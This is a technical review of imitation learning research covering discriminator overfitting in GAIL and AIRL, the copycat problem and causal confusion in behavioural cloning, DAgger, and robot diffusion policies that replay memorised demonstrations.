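Many games generate a new level for each episode, which gives the discriminator many irrelevant details to memorise. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) illustrates this with a game whose levels contain 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies. Three demonstrations cover at most three of the 60 combinations. If the agent is in a level with one object and four enemies, and no demonstration has that combination, the discriminator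 can identify the agent from these counts alone, whatever the agent does.

Their solution has two stages. In the first stage, the generator produces a small, fixed set of levels, and the expert demonstrates each one once. AIRL learns its reward while the agent practises only in those levels, so the discriminator can't use the level to tell the agent from the expert. In the second, a new agent trains on that reward with the full generator. Żołna and colleagues' experiment with copied block positions used the same idea.

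In MiniGrid, the agent had to cross two or three connected rooms to reach a goal. With 40 levels and 40 demonstrations, the new agent performed almost as well as the expert in newly generated levels. With 30, the reward worked in the demonstrated levels but not in new ones. Ordinary AIRL, which trained on levels from the full generator from the start, failed with 40 and 100 demonstrations and needed 1,000 to come close to the expert. With 40, its discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero, as one would expect if the discriminator had memorised the levels.

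The results were similar in DeepCrawl, a dungeon game. The two-stage method needed 20 demonstrations to learn to collect potions or cross a maze, and 10 to learn to attack from a distance. Ordinary AIRL failed at all three tasks with 100 demonstrations. With 1,000, it did about as well as the two-stage method on the first two tasks but still failed at the third.

Labyrinth's rule that agents could practise only in the demonstrated mazes therefore has advantages as well as drawbacks. It prevents the discriminator from recognising the expert by the maze, but the policy sees no other layouts. Sestini and colleagues removed the drawback by restricting practice only while learning the reward. They also trained GAIL in the fixed levels and tested its policy unchanged in new ones. These are the average scores there:

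| Task | AIRL reward, new agent | GAIL policy, same number of levels | GAIL policy, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid rooms (40 levels) | 12.19 | 9.00 | 9.21 |
| Potions (20 levels) | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.38 |
| Maze (20 levels) | 141.87 | 33.77 | 66.00 |
| Ranged attack (20 levels) | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

The comparison gives AIRL an advantage because only its agent trained with the full generator. It still shows that a reward learned from a few dozen levels can guide training on new ones.

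### Several policy steps for each discriminator step

Sestini and colleagues also changed the training schedule. In the original AIRL, the discriminator is updated after every policy update, using only the episodes from that update. The discriminator can easily separate such a small, uniform batch from the demonstrations for reasons unrelated to the task. Sestini and colleagues updated the policy three times for each discriminator update (five times in the DeepCrawl maze) and added stored episodes from earlier rounds. In their ablation, the larger set of agent data and reward rescaling made training more stable on most tasks. They did not test the number of policy updates separately from the stored episodes, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

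*On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that agents performed about equally well on three control tasks whether a simple reward model was updated once or ten times per round. However, the experiments used 500 demonstrations per task and kept most of the reward network fixed, so the risk of memorisation was much lower.

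Sestini and colleagues trained the new agent with an earlier checkpoint of the reward model, because the final one may have overfitted. The final one may also have lost the ability to score unskilled behaviour, since by the end of training the discriminator is comparing the expert with an agent that is almost as good. A new agent needs those scores because it starts out unskilled.

They also extended every episode to a fixed length. Otherwise, an agent that received mostly negative rewards could improve its total by ending the episode quickly, as in the AIRL example with the dim screen.

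### What GAIL's generalisation bound covers

The theory of GAIL makes the difference between accidental and systematic cues precise. Chen, Wang and colleagues define the distance between two policies through a class R of possible reward functions:

d(π, π′) = the largest value over r in R of (average reward of π under r − average reward of π′ under r)

GAIL cannot measure this distance from the expert itself. It measures the distance from the n recorded demonstrations, each T steps long. GAIL generalises, in their sense, if the two distances are nearly equal. Leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level, their theorem states

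extra distance from the expert ≤ B × √(ζ × log N / (nT)) + ε

The left side is how much further the learned policy is from the true expert than the best available policy is. B is the largest reward the class allows, N measures how rich the class is, and ε is the error left by imperfect training. ζ is larger when the expert's behaviour takes longer to become independent of its starting point, because successive steps then contain much of the same information. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves the first term.

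This applies to the memorised block positions. The extra blocks are placed at random for both expert and agent, so their positions can identify the 100 recordings but not the expert's behaviour in general. A discriminator that memorises them measures a large distance between the agent and the recordings, even though the true distance between the agent and the expert may be small. This error was visible on the 25 held-out demonstrations, and the theorem guarantees that it shrinks with more demonstrations or a simpler class of rewards.

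The theorem does not help with the differently coloured gripper, because every demonstration by that expert shows the same gripper, which makes its colour a true property of the distribution that GAIL is supposed to match. Like the earlier bound for GAIL, the theorem also does not cover new environments, because it assumes that the effects of actions never change. Even if a level generator counts as one environment, ζ would have to reflect how long it takes to see many layouts, so 40 demonstrations would count as roughly 40 data points, however many steps each one contains.

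For a neural network with D layers of width d, log N grows roughly with d²D. With three layers of width 100, d²D is 30,000, so the bound becomes informative only with far more than 30,000 nearly independent steps, and typical benchmarks have a few hundred.

Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that if the class of rewards is made too small, two very different policies can have a distance close to zero. For example, a discriminator that can only measure how close the agent is to a ball would give a high reward to any agent that stays next to the ball.

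*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a faster rate than earlier theory, but again only for a single environment. Its method penalises large rewards and departures from a reference policy. With N demonstrations and K practice episodes, the error is of order 1/K + 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about ten times as much data, compared with a hundred times under a square-root law. The result applies to the objective with both penalties included, for a fixed penalty strength.

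### Which regulariser works best?

The largest comparison of regularisers does not test new conditions either. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on walking, running and hand-manipulation tasks. Each agent had 11 demonstrations, with only every 20th step kept. They varied more than 50 design choices, including seven ways to regularise the discriminator, and scored each agent by its average return during training.

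Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks, but it helped on harder ones, such as making a humanoid run or a robotic hand open a door. Spectral normalisation was best overall, with gradient penalties only slightly behind. Two standard methods from supervised learning did as well as gradient penalties: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Both of these needed unusual settings. The best dropout variant hid half of the discriminator's inputs, and the best weight decay was much stronger than in supervised learning.

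Training the discriminator very slowly had a similar effect. Without a regulariser inside the network, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Regularisation helped more with human demonstrations than with demonstrations from a trained program, and human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator can overfit more easily to a person's habits than to a program's.

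These rankings measure how quickly an agent learns in the training environment, so they cannot predict which discriminator will ignore an irrelevant object or produce a reward that works in a new maze. Spectral normalisation ranked first but failed in Żołna and colleagues' experiments with extra blocks, and the GAIL variant that did worse than ordinary GAIL throughout MAGICAL included a gradient penalty.

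A good score on some of these tasks does not show that the discriminator is useful, because an agent could score well with a constant positive reward. GAIL's reward is always positive, so an agent collects more of it by making the episode last longer. In five of the ten tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops an object, and staying upright is much of what the task requires. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that GAIL's reward had a clear advantage on these tasks, which disappeared when the researchers corrected for episode length.

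### Discriminators in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods use the same regularisers more or less by default. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a gradient penalty as standard and search for a better formula to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. A language model proposed and combined candidate formulas, and the best one outperformed those of GAIL and AIRL in environments not used in the search. The formula generalised to these environments, but each agent still trained from scratch with demonstrations from its own environment. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) uses spectral normalisation for stability and adds a penalty on large weights only for its real robot.

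Other methods change which features the discriminator uses. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds a penalty meant to favour features whose link to expert behaviour stays the same across different conditions. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the discriminator's inputs. In its traffic simulations, an ordinary discriminator gave a well-driven car a low score when two neighbouring cars collided, because such collisions are rare in real recordings. Training became less stable as more neighbours were included in the discriminator's input. DecompGAIL scores the car against the map and against each neighbour separately, so the discriminator has no information about how the neighbours interact. Fine-tuning with this method raised a cloned policy's realism score from 0.7836 to 0.7889, a small gain but enough for first place on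 a public leaderboard.

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) replaces the discriminator with a reward that doesn't depend on an adversary. It argues that a perfect discriminator gives the agent a nearly constant reward, and that adversarial rewards keep changing during training.

Two results from late 2026 show that the discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its reward is useful. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game, GAIL's training looked healthy because the discriminator was right 55% to 60% of the time, close to the 50% that theory predicts for perfect imitation. But the agent played badly. The discriminator's scores fell steadily as the player's peg got further from the ball, and staying near the ball is only a small part of playing well.

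*TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) used adversarial imitation to improve a seven-billion-parameter robot policy that succeeded in 26.2% of trials before this training. When the discriminator received joint positions and actions as inputs, its accuracy reached almost 99.8% within a few steps, and the policy did not improve. Weaker discriminator training reduced the accuracy to 70–80%, but success stayed at about 26%. Removing the actions from the discriminator's inputs also made no difference at first. Success rose to 68.8% only in a run that also used a much higher learning rate for the policy, and further training with more updates per batch raised it to 76.6%. Making the discriminator less accurate was not enough, but the runs don't isolate a single cause of the improvement because several settings changed between them.

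## Policies that repeat their previous action

A self-driving car can fail in the same way as the copycat policy that hit the wall at the first corner of the maze. Suppose a car has two actions, throttle and brake, and the expert repeats its previous action in 95 of 100 steps. Repeating the last action is then right 95% of the time. Suppose also that the best rule the network can learn from the camera image, such as "brake if the light is red or the road is blocked", is right 92% of the time. Behavioural cloning trains the network to predict the recorded actions as accurately as possible, so it favours repeating the last action over using the image.

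With these numbers, a network that uses both inputs still predicts best by repeating the last action. Suppose the last action was "brake" and the image rule predicts "throttle". Either the expert kept braking and the image rule is wrong (0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076), or the expert switched and the image rule is right (0.05 × 0.92 = 0.046). Braking is still more probable, at 62%. A policy that always takes its most probable action therefore never switches, and a car that has stopped at a red light stays there after the light turns green.

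Validation on recorded driving hides the problem because the previous action in the input is always the expert's. When the light turns green, the copycat policy gets one step wrong. The next input already contains the expert's "throttle", so the policy is right again. On the road, the previous action is the policy's own, so if it misses the switch, it keeps repeating its mistake and stays stopped for the rest of the trip.

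Wen, Lin and colleagues named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions can easily be inferred from the policy's input. Both conditions are common. Successive camera frames show whether a car was speeding up or slowing down, even when the input doesn't list past actions. In the 100 hours of simulated driving that Chuang, Yang and colleagues used in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), the expert's steering and acceleration barely changed in 68.8% of steps.

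### Brake lights and causal confusion

A similar mistake can happen with a single image. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that receives the whole image can learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. With the dashboard covered, the network has less information but drives better, because it has to base its braking on what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

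Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. In copycat behaviour, this is the previous action. Intervening on an input can reveal the confusion. For example, if a passenger switched on the dashboard brake light by hand, an expert driver would not brake, but a policy that had learned to brake whenever the light was on would.

To produce the effect on purpose, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. They trained a second set of policies with the same architecture and demonstrations but without this input. Both sets reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. With more demonstrations, the policies without the extra input approached the expert's score, while the others needed far more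 data to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had a lower validation loss but also a lower score than the policy that didn't.

They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V, in which nobody had deliberately added a misleading clue. Giving the policy the car's past positions reduced its prediction error on held-out data from 0.989 to 0.834. But when the policy drove, its distance score fell from 269 to 145 and its average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, though collisions varied a lot.

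The true causes of the expert's actions are hard to identify from statistics on the recordings. MountainCar's physics is deterministic, so the current state adds almost no information once the previous state and action are known. After accounting for those, the two inputs that determine the expert's action carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information about it, and the misleading input carried 0.027 bits.

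De Haan and colleagues therefore propose choosing which inputs the policy may use by trial and error. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets of n inputs, so they train a single network on randomly chosen subsets, hiding the other inputs and telling the network which ones are hidden. Then they run the policy with different subsets, record the total score of each episode, and use linear regression to estimate how much each input contributes to the score. In later episodes, they favour the subsets with the best estimated scores. For Atari, a separate network first compresses each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which serve as the inputs.

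In MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the correct inputs within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, it brought the score back to that of a policy trained on compressed images without the planted number. A variant that queries the expert on states where the subsets' predictions differ most also worked in MountainCar and Hopper, but not in the Atari games.

The method needs either a score for each episode or an expert available to answer queries, and people often choose imitation learning because they have no score. It also needs the misleading information to be in its own inputs. Mixing the three MountainCar inputs together lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

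### Removing only the harmful part of the history

An observation history contains both useful and misleading information. For example, two frames of a moving car show its speed, which the policy needs, but also the driver's previous action, which the policy can learn to repeat. Hiding the older frame removes both pieces of information.

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary cloning with two observations produced copycat policies in six simulated control tasks, where the policy received joint positions but no velocities. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, it predicted the cloned policy's actions more accurately than the expert's, and the policies whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's tended to score worst. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some policies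 cloned for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never started moving.

Their method splits the policy into an encoder, which turns the observations into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an action. An adversary tries to recover the previous action from the features, and the encoder learns to make it fail:

minimise (error in the current action) − α × (adversary's error in the previous action)

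The adversary also receives the expert's current action, so the encoder only has to erase information about the previous action that the current action does not already contain. Otherwise, because consecutive actions are usually similar, the encoder would also have to erase information the decoder needs to predict the current action. The full method adds a bottleneck like the one Peng and colleagues put into the discriminator.

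These are the average rewards. DAgger had 1,000 expert queries, except on Humanoid, where it had 500,000:

| Task | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | Two observations, adversary and bottleneck | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
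| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |

History improved ordinary cloning in five of the six tasks, so copycat behaviour does not always make history harmful. It can instead reduce the benefit.

On Hopper, choosing between two policies by their prediction error on validation data would have meant picking the worse one. Ordinary cloning with two observations had a validation error of 0.00089 and a reward of 293. With the adversary alone, the error was more than ten times higher, at 0.00948, but the reward was 683.

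Two simpler remedies change the training data. ChauffeurNet, a 2018 driving system, hid the car's past motion in half of its training examples. Another method gives more weight to the steps where the expert's action changes. If each of the five switches in the car example counts as ten steps, repeating the previous action is right on only 95 of 145 weighted steps, or 66%, and choosing the action based on the road becomes the better rule.

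Removing the previous action from a policy's input may only lead the policy to copy a similar input. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone policy copied the last velocity command it had sent. Without that command in its input, the policy copied the drone's measured velocity, which is nearly the same number.

### Predicting the change in action

The adversary did not clearly help with images, and Wen and colleagues left that problem unsolved. Chuang and colleagues addressed it with two networks. A memory network takes the last seven frames and predicts the change in the expert's action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, instead of the action itself. A policy network takes the current frame and the memory network's internal features and predicts the action.

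In the car example, "no change" is still the right prediction in 95 of 100 steps. But that prediction doesn't indicate whether the car is braking or accelerating, so the policy network has to get that from the current image. The researchers also don't use the policy network's errors to update the memory network, which could otherwise learn to pass on the previous action.

They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on routes that the car had to finish in time and without a collision. The policy had no speedometer reading. The table gives the average number of successful episodes over three training runs, so only figures within a column are comparable:

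| Method | Training town, regular traffic | Training town, dense traffic | New town, regular traffic | New town, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one frame | 37.6 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| Cloning, seven frames | 67.1 | 34.1 | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| Seven frames, adversary | 58.0 | 31.2 | 21.3 | 8.3 |
| Seven frames, extra weight on switches | 74.4 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 16.3 |
| Seven frames, predicted change | 78.1 | 52.0 | 40.7 | 25.7 |
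| DAgger, 150,000 queries | 69.7 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 12.0 |

In many of the failures of ordinary cloning with seven frames, the car stopped for an obstacle and did not restart before time ran out, closely matching the example. The policy with one frame did much worse, so discarding the history did not solve the problem.

A more direct test used moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going. The researchers replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. Although the current image was unchanged, the ordinary policy now chose to stop in 40.9% of cases. The policy with extra weight on switches stopped in 23.0% of cases, and the one with the predicted change in 16.2%. This last policy still depends on apparent motion more than it should, but much less than the ordinary one.

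The improvement is better established than its explanation. A policy whose memory network was trained to predict the previous action, which should be the most harmful choice, still succeeded in 47.0 episodes in dense traffic, compared with 52.0 for the proposed method and 34.1 for ordinary cloning. Much of the gain may therefore come from processing the current frame in a separate network.

### New goals after the same second of driving

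Recorded traffic makes a poor test because a driver's next action usually follows from the previous one. To break that link, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) takes the first second of real journeys from the Waymo Open Dataset and generates other destinations that the car could reach by turning, changing lane or going straight. This turns 3,888 scenarios into about 9,100. The simulator is closed-loop, so the planner's own choices determine where the car is at the next step.

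The imitation planner, a network called MTR, proposes six trajectories at a time. When it followed the most probable one, it reached the original destination in 51% of scenarios, but the new set's destination in only 21%. When the researchers always chose the proposal that ended nearest the goal, the 21% figure rose to 31%.

Copycat behaviour is only one possible reason for the drop. A planner that follows its most probable trajectory regardless of the goal has no information that it should turn left. The new set may also contain harder manoeuvres, and there are no human recordings to show how often a good driver would complete them. The 31% figure is fairer, but even there the goal is used only to choose among trajectories that the planner produced without it.

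Adding reinforcement learning, with the goal as an input and a reward for reaching it, raised completion in the new set from 31% to 50%. Cars got stuck in 1% of scenarios, down from 45%. But collisions rose from 16% to 22% and driving off the road from 9% to 27%, so many of the cars that no longer got stuck had an accident instead.

### Long histories in 2026

Newer robot policies work better with long histories than the older results suggest. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of future actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The policies used histories of up to 80 frames in simulation and 92 on a real robot.

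A longer history did not reduce success at lifting an object, even with only 25 demonstrations. It did reduce success at pushing a T-shaped block and fitting a square nut onto a peg when demonstrations were scarce, but the loss shrank as the researchers added more. The network's design also affected success. A transformer that earlier researchers had used failed in many of the same tests, which may be why they concluded that long histories don't work.

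In one task, the robot had to push a block to the centre and later return it to the side it came from, which required memory. With 24 demonstrations, policies with long histories often failed to push the block properly. When they did push it properly, they usually returned it to the correct side. The policies could therefore use the history to remember the side, but they had become worse at pushing.

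On the nut task with 50 demonstrations and an older network design, longer histories lowered both the validation loss and the success rate, a warning sign also seen in earlier work. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting that makes covariate shift worse. They didn't test for copying, and they note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies. Each result comes from one training run.

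Predicting many actions at once may protect these policies. If the expert's action has an independent 5% chance of changing at each step, repeating the last action for 16 steps is entirely right only 0.95¹⁶ = 44% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues report that *BPP* (2026) credits such action sequences for the cases where long histories work. The diffusion policies also learned to output their past actions, the information that Wen and colleagues tried to erase, so knowing the previous action is evidently not always harmful.

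When data were scarce, training on a mixture of short and long histories raised success by a factor of 1.25 to 2, depending on the task, over the best ordinary training with a long history. *BPP* instead gives the policy only a few meaningful frames from the past. According to *BPP*, a long sequence of observations contains other irrelevant patterns besides the previous action, so removing that action would not make every long history safe.

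In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate exactly, for small problems, the minimum memory of its history that a policy needs to imitate an expert. In one task, a robot briefly sees on which side to grasp an object and in which of two slots to place it, and then has to wait. It needs two bits of memory until the grasp, one bit until the placement, and none afterwards. The rest of the history is unnecessary for imitating the expert, even if it is informative about the world. In another task, the robot could infer which of up to 512 masses an object had, but the mass never affected the expert's choice, so the robot needed no memory during the grasp.

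Learning which bits to keep in memory is harder than calculating how many are needed. With camera images and the longest wait, policies trained in the ordinary way succeeded in 8% of attempts. Success rose to 57% when training also required the memory to help predict the expert's later actions.

A small memory would not by itself stop a driving policy from repeating its previous action, since one bit is enough to store "brake" or "throttle". Li and colleagues also found that a policy can store information in the robot's posture, outside the memory they were measuring. A stationary car's speed likewise records its last decision.

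### When a policy's own actions count as evidence

Most of this evidence concerns behavioural cloning. Unlike behavioural cloning, DAgger and GAIL train on histories that contain the learner's own actions.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues explain in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) why this matters when the expert knows something the learner does not. In their simplest example, the expert knows which one of five levers is correct in each episode. Each pull produces a "right" or "wrong" signal, which is sometimes false. The learner receives the whole history of pulls and signals.

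Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 80% of the time and the signal is false 30% of the time. The learner has no information at first, so it pulls lever 1 at random and receives the signal "wrong". The probability that lever 1 is correct should fall from 20% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7), about 10%.

A cloned policy calculates something else, because in its training data every pull came from an expert who knew the answer. An expert pulls lever 1 with probability 0.8 if it is correct and 0.05 if another lever is. Including that factor gives

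(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.7) = 63%

After a random pull of lever 1 and a "wrong" signal, the policy becomes more confident in lever 1. It then pulls the lever again, which raises its confidence further. In the experiment with these settings, the cloned learner kept repeating its first choice and was right in one episode out of five, even after 2,000 pulls. The learner that practised matched the expert. Cloning worked in some other settings, for example when the expert made more mistakes, because an unreliable expert's actions are weaker evidence.

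The car at the green light fits this account. If a human driver is braking, there is probably a reason, perhaps a pedestrian hidden from the camera. The policy's own braking is no evidence of a pedestrian, but cloning gives it the same weight as the human's.

DAgger corrects this by adding expert labels for the states the car reaches. Suppose the copycat car stands at a green light for 100 steps, and the expert labels every one "throttle". Repeating the previous action is wrong on all 100, so its accuracy over these and the original 100 steps combined falls from 95% to 47.5%. In GAIL, the discriminator receives 100 examples of braking at a green light from the agent and hardly any from the expert, so it gives that behaviour a reward close to zero.

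Swamy and colleagues prove a general version for long episodes. They compare the average reward per step of expert and learner, and the gap between the two has these limits:

- **DAgger:** the error that remains late in the episode, times the cost of recovering from one wrong action.
- **GAIL:** the mismatch in rewards that remains late in the episode.
- **Behavioural cloning:** the sum of the errors from all steps, including the early ones.

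Early errors are unavoidable when the learner has to discover something the expert already knows. They don't affect the long-run performance of DAgger and GAIL, but in some problems they permanently worsen a cloned policy's performance, even if its error on the expert's histories eventually falls to zero.

The result requires that the hidden fact stay the same throughout the episode and that the history eventually reveal enough to judge actions almost as well as someone who knows the fact. It must also be possible to recover from an early mistake without much loss, and the policy family must contain a policy that learns from the history in this way.

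Two experiments with simulated robots agree with the theory for DAgger. In the first, HalfCheetah had to run at a target speed given only to the expert, while the learner received a signal showing whether it was above or below that speed. In the second, Ant received its target speed only at step 200. In both tasks, adding the last five time steps to the input made the cloned policy worse. It caused no sharp decline for DAgger, which eventually predicted the expert's actions better with this history than without it. Neither experiment included GAIL.

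For GAIL, the best evidence comes from de Haan and colleagues. Adding the previous action to the input in Hopper made no significant difference to GAIL's training. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes, compared with tens for their own method, and it never did better than chance in the Atari games. DAgger also overcame the effect of the added action, after hundreds of expert queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

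### What practice leaves

Practice can fix the copycat failure when the mistake is visible and reversible, as when a car waits at a green light. Practice doesn't help if the learner never observes the reason for the expert's action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to hidden facts that change during an episode. Swamy and colleagues point out that if such a fact affects the learner's observations for only one step, a longer history can't improve the learner's estimate of it.

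Some mistakes also cause harm before the policy's history shows that anything is wrong. For example, a car that keeps accelerating because it was accelerating a moment ago may hit a pedestrian. The bound on DAgger's error includes the loss incurred while recovering from a mistake, which is very large in this case.

DAgger's guarantees also don't cover places where the agent did not practise. In CARLA's training town, DAgger raised the number of successes in dense traffic from 34.1 to 42.7. In dense traffic in the new town, it had 12.0 successes, compared with 15.3 for ordinary cloning with the same history, a difference within the variation between runs. In the new town's regular traffic, DAgger did somewhat better than cloning, with 34.0 successes to 27.0. The method that predicts changes in action beat DAgger in all four conditions without any practice, so 150,000 expert labels were not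 enough to give DAgger its theoretical advantage.

Shortening the history prevents some copying but can leave the policy without information it needs. In another of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to carry a brick to the centre of the table and later take it back. A policy with only four frames of history could not distinguish the two halves of the task, because grasping the brick looks the same both times. It switched between the two plans, moved jerkily and often missed the brick. Doubling the number of demonstrations did not solve the problem.

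## Robot diffusion policies that replay stored action sequences

Success rates alone could not show whether the Labyrinth agents were replaying their demonstrations. A more direct test is to compare an agent's movements with the recorded ones. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with a robot arm in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* and found that the arm kept repeating recorded movements even when a picture of a cat replaced one of its two camera views.

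The experiments used an arm trained by behavioural cloning and did not test GAIL, AIRL or DAgger. The result is still relevant to those methods because DAgger fits its policy by the same kind of supervised learning, and researchers can make the comparison for any imitation agent using only demonstrations and rollouts.

### How a diffusion policy chooses actions

A diffusion policy, as in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, turns random noise into a short sequence of future actions. During training, the program adds random noise to a recorded sequence, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the camera images. *PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard loss as the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, o)‖², where ε is the added noise, ε_θ the network's prediction, x_t the noisy sequence, t the noise level and o the observation. To act, the policy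 starts with random noise and removes the predicted noise in small steps. The robot carries out the resulting sequence, takes new images and generates the next one.

With a finite set of recordings, the policy that minimises this loss memorises them. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, give the exact solution, which pulls the noisy action towards a weighted average of the stored actions, with more weight on closer ones. Suppose two stored actions, 0 cm and 10 cm, suit the current observation equally well, and the noisy action is at 6 cm. Ignoring a scaling factor, their weights are 40% and 60% when the noise has a standard deviation of 5 cm. When the standard deviation has shrunk to 1 cm, the 10 cm action has more than 99.99% of the weight, so the policy ends up at 10 cm instead of between the two.

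Almost every camera image in a set of demonstrations occurs only once, with one action sequence. A network that fit the training data perfectly would therefore return exactly that sequence for that image. The training loss does not determine what the network does with a new image, so only an experiment can show whether it still replays a stored sequence.

### Thirty cups and a gap

He and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations of the arm grasping a cup, one for each of 30 evenly spaced positions, and left an empty square in the middle of the workspace. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the wrist. After checking that it could reproduce the 30 grasps, they tested it in four kinds of new condition:

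- the cup stood between training positions;
- the cup moved slowly through the empty square;
- the cup moved out of the fixed camera's view;
- the cup stayed at a training position, but the scene contained unfamiliar objects or different lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog replaced the fixed camera's image.

For each run, they calculated a similarity score:

S = 1 − (distance to the nearest training sequence) / (distance between the nearest and second-nearest training sequences)

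Distance here is the average gap between matching points on two paths. If the two nearest training paths are 10 cm apart and the robot's path is 1 cm from the closer one, S is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. A path halfway between them scores 0.5, and an exact replay scores 1.

A high score is stronger evidence of replay when the cup is far from every training position. Suppose the cup is in the centre of a square formed by four training positions, and the correct path shifts in proportion to the cup's position. The correct path is then about 0.71 of the square's side from the nearest recording, so a policy that follows it scores 0.29. But if the cup is only 1 cm from a training position and the next one is 10 cm away, a policy that adapts correctly also scores 0.9.

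He and colleagues report that the policy almost exactly reproduced a training sequence in every test. When the cup was between training positions, the policy followed the recording for one of the surrounding positions. When there were distractors, it usually followed the same one or two recordings. The cat and dog tests are less extreme than they sound, because the wrist camera still showed the real scene.

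"Almost exactly" may be too strong for the empty square. Paper Notes' *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a machine-written summary of the group's 2026 conference paper, lists a score of 0.84 with distractors but only 0.69 in the square. If those scores are accurate, the robot's path in the square differed from the nearest recording by almost a third of the distance between neighbouring recordings.

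### Replacing the policy with a lookup table

If the policy works by lookup, an explicit table should perform as well. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). Its encoder turns the two camera images and, optionally, the arm's pose into a short list of numbers, called a code. They trained the encoder to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same observation and different codes to different observations. The table stores the code of every recorded frame. At run time, the program finds the stored code most similar to the current one and replays the actions that followed that frame.

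The table and the diffusion policy both succeeded in all 30 training positions. The table took about 0.009 seconds per decision and used 45.5 MB of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 GB.

The lookup table's grasping success depended on the encoder. A table that compared raw pixels also identified the right demonstration every time, but it completed the grasp in only 63.3% of cases. With a good encoder, a lookup policy can recognise a familiar situation under different lighting. This is a form of generalisation, even though the policy cannot produce a new movement.

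If even the table's best match is below a chosen similarity threshold, the program labels the observation unfamiliar and switches to a safe fallback. The diffusion policy had no such check and chose the wrong recording in two of seven altered scenes. At one threshold, the table chose correctly in five of the seven and flagged the other two. At a stricter threshold, it flagged all seven, including scenes the table could have handled, so someone has to tune the threshold for each use.

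### When memorising is enough

He et al. argue that memorisation helps when demonstrations are scarce. A recorded movement has already worked in at least one situation, and the robot takes new images after each short sequence, so it can switch to a different recording if the situation changes. The nearest-state program that almost matched the expert in Hopper worked in a similar way.

He and colleagues' results support this only for familiar positions. Their similarity score measures recall rather than success, and they say they do not claim that the replayed actions were effective. They report completed grasps for the 30 training positions but not for cups between them, where a replayed grasp may miss. The main analysis also covers only one short task, although a later version of the paper adds two simulated benchmarks.

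To show that overfitting is necessary, they held out a third of the data and tracked the validation loss. It was lowest after about 650 training steps, when the policy still could not accurately reproduce even its training actions. This shows that the lowest validation loss is a bad place to stop training, as Park and Levine's results also suggest, but it does not show that a policy has to memorise to work.

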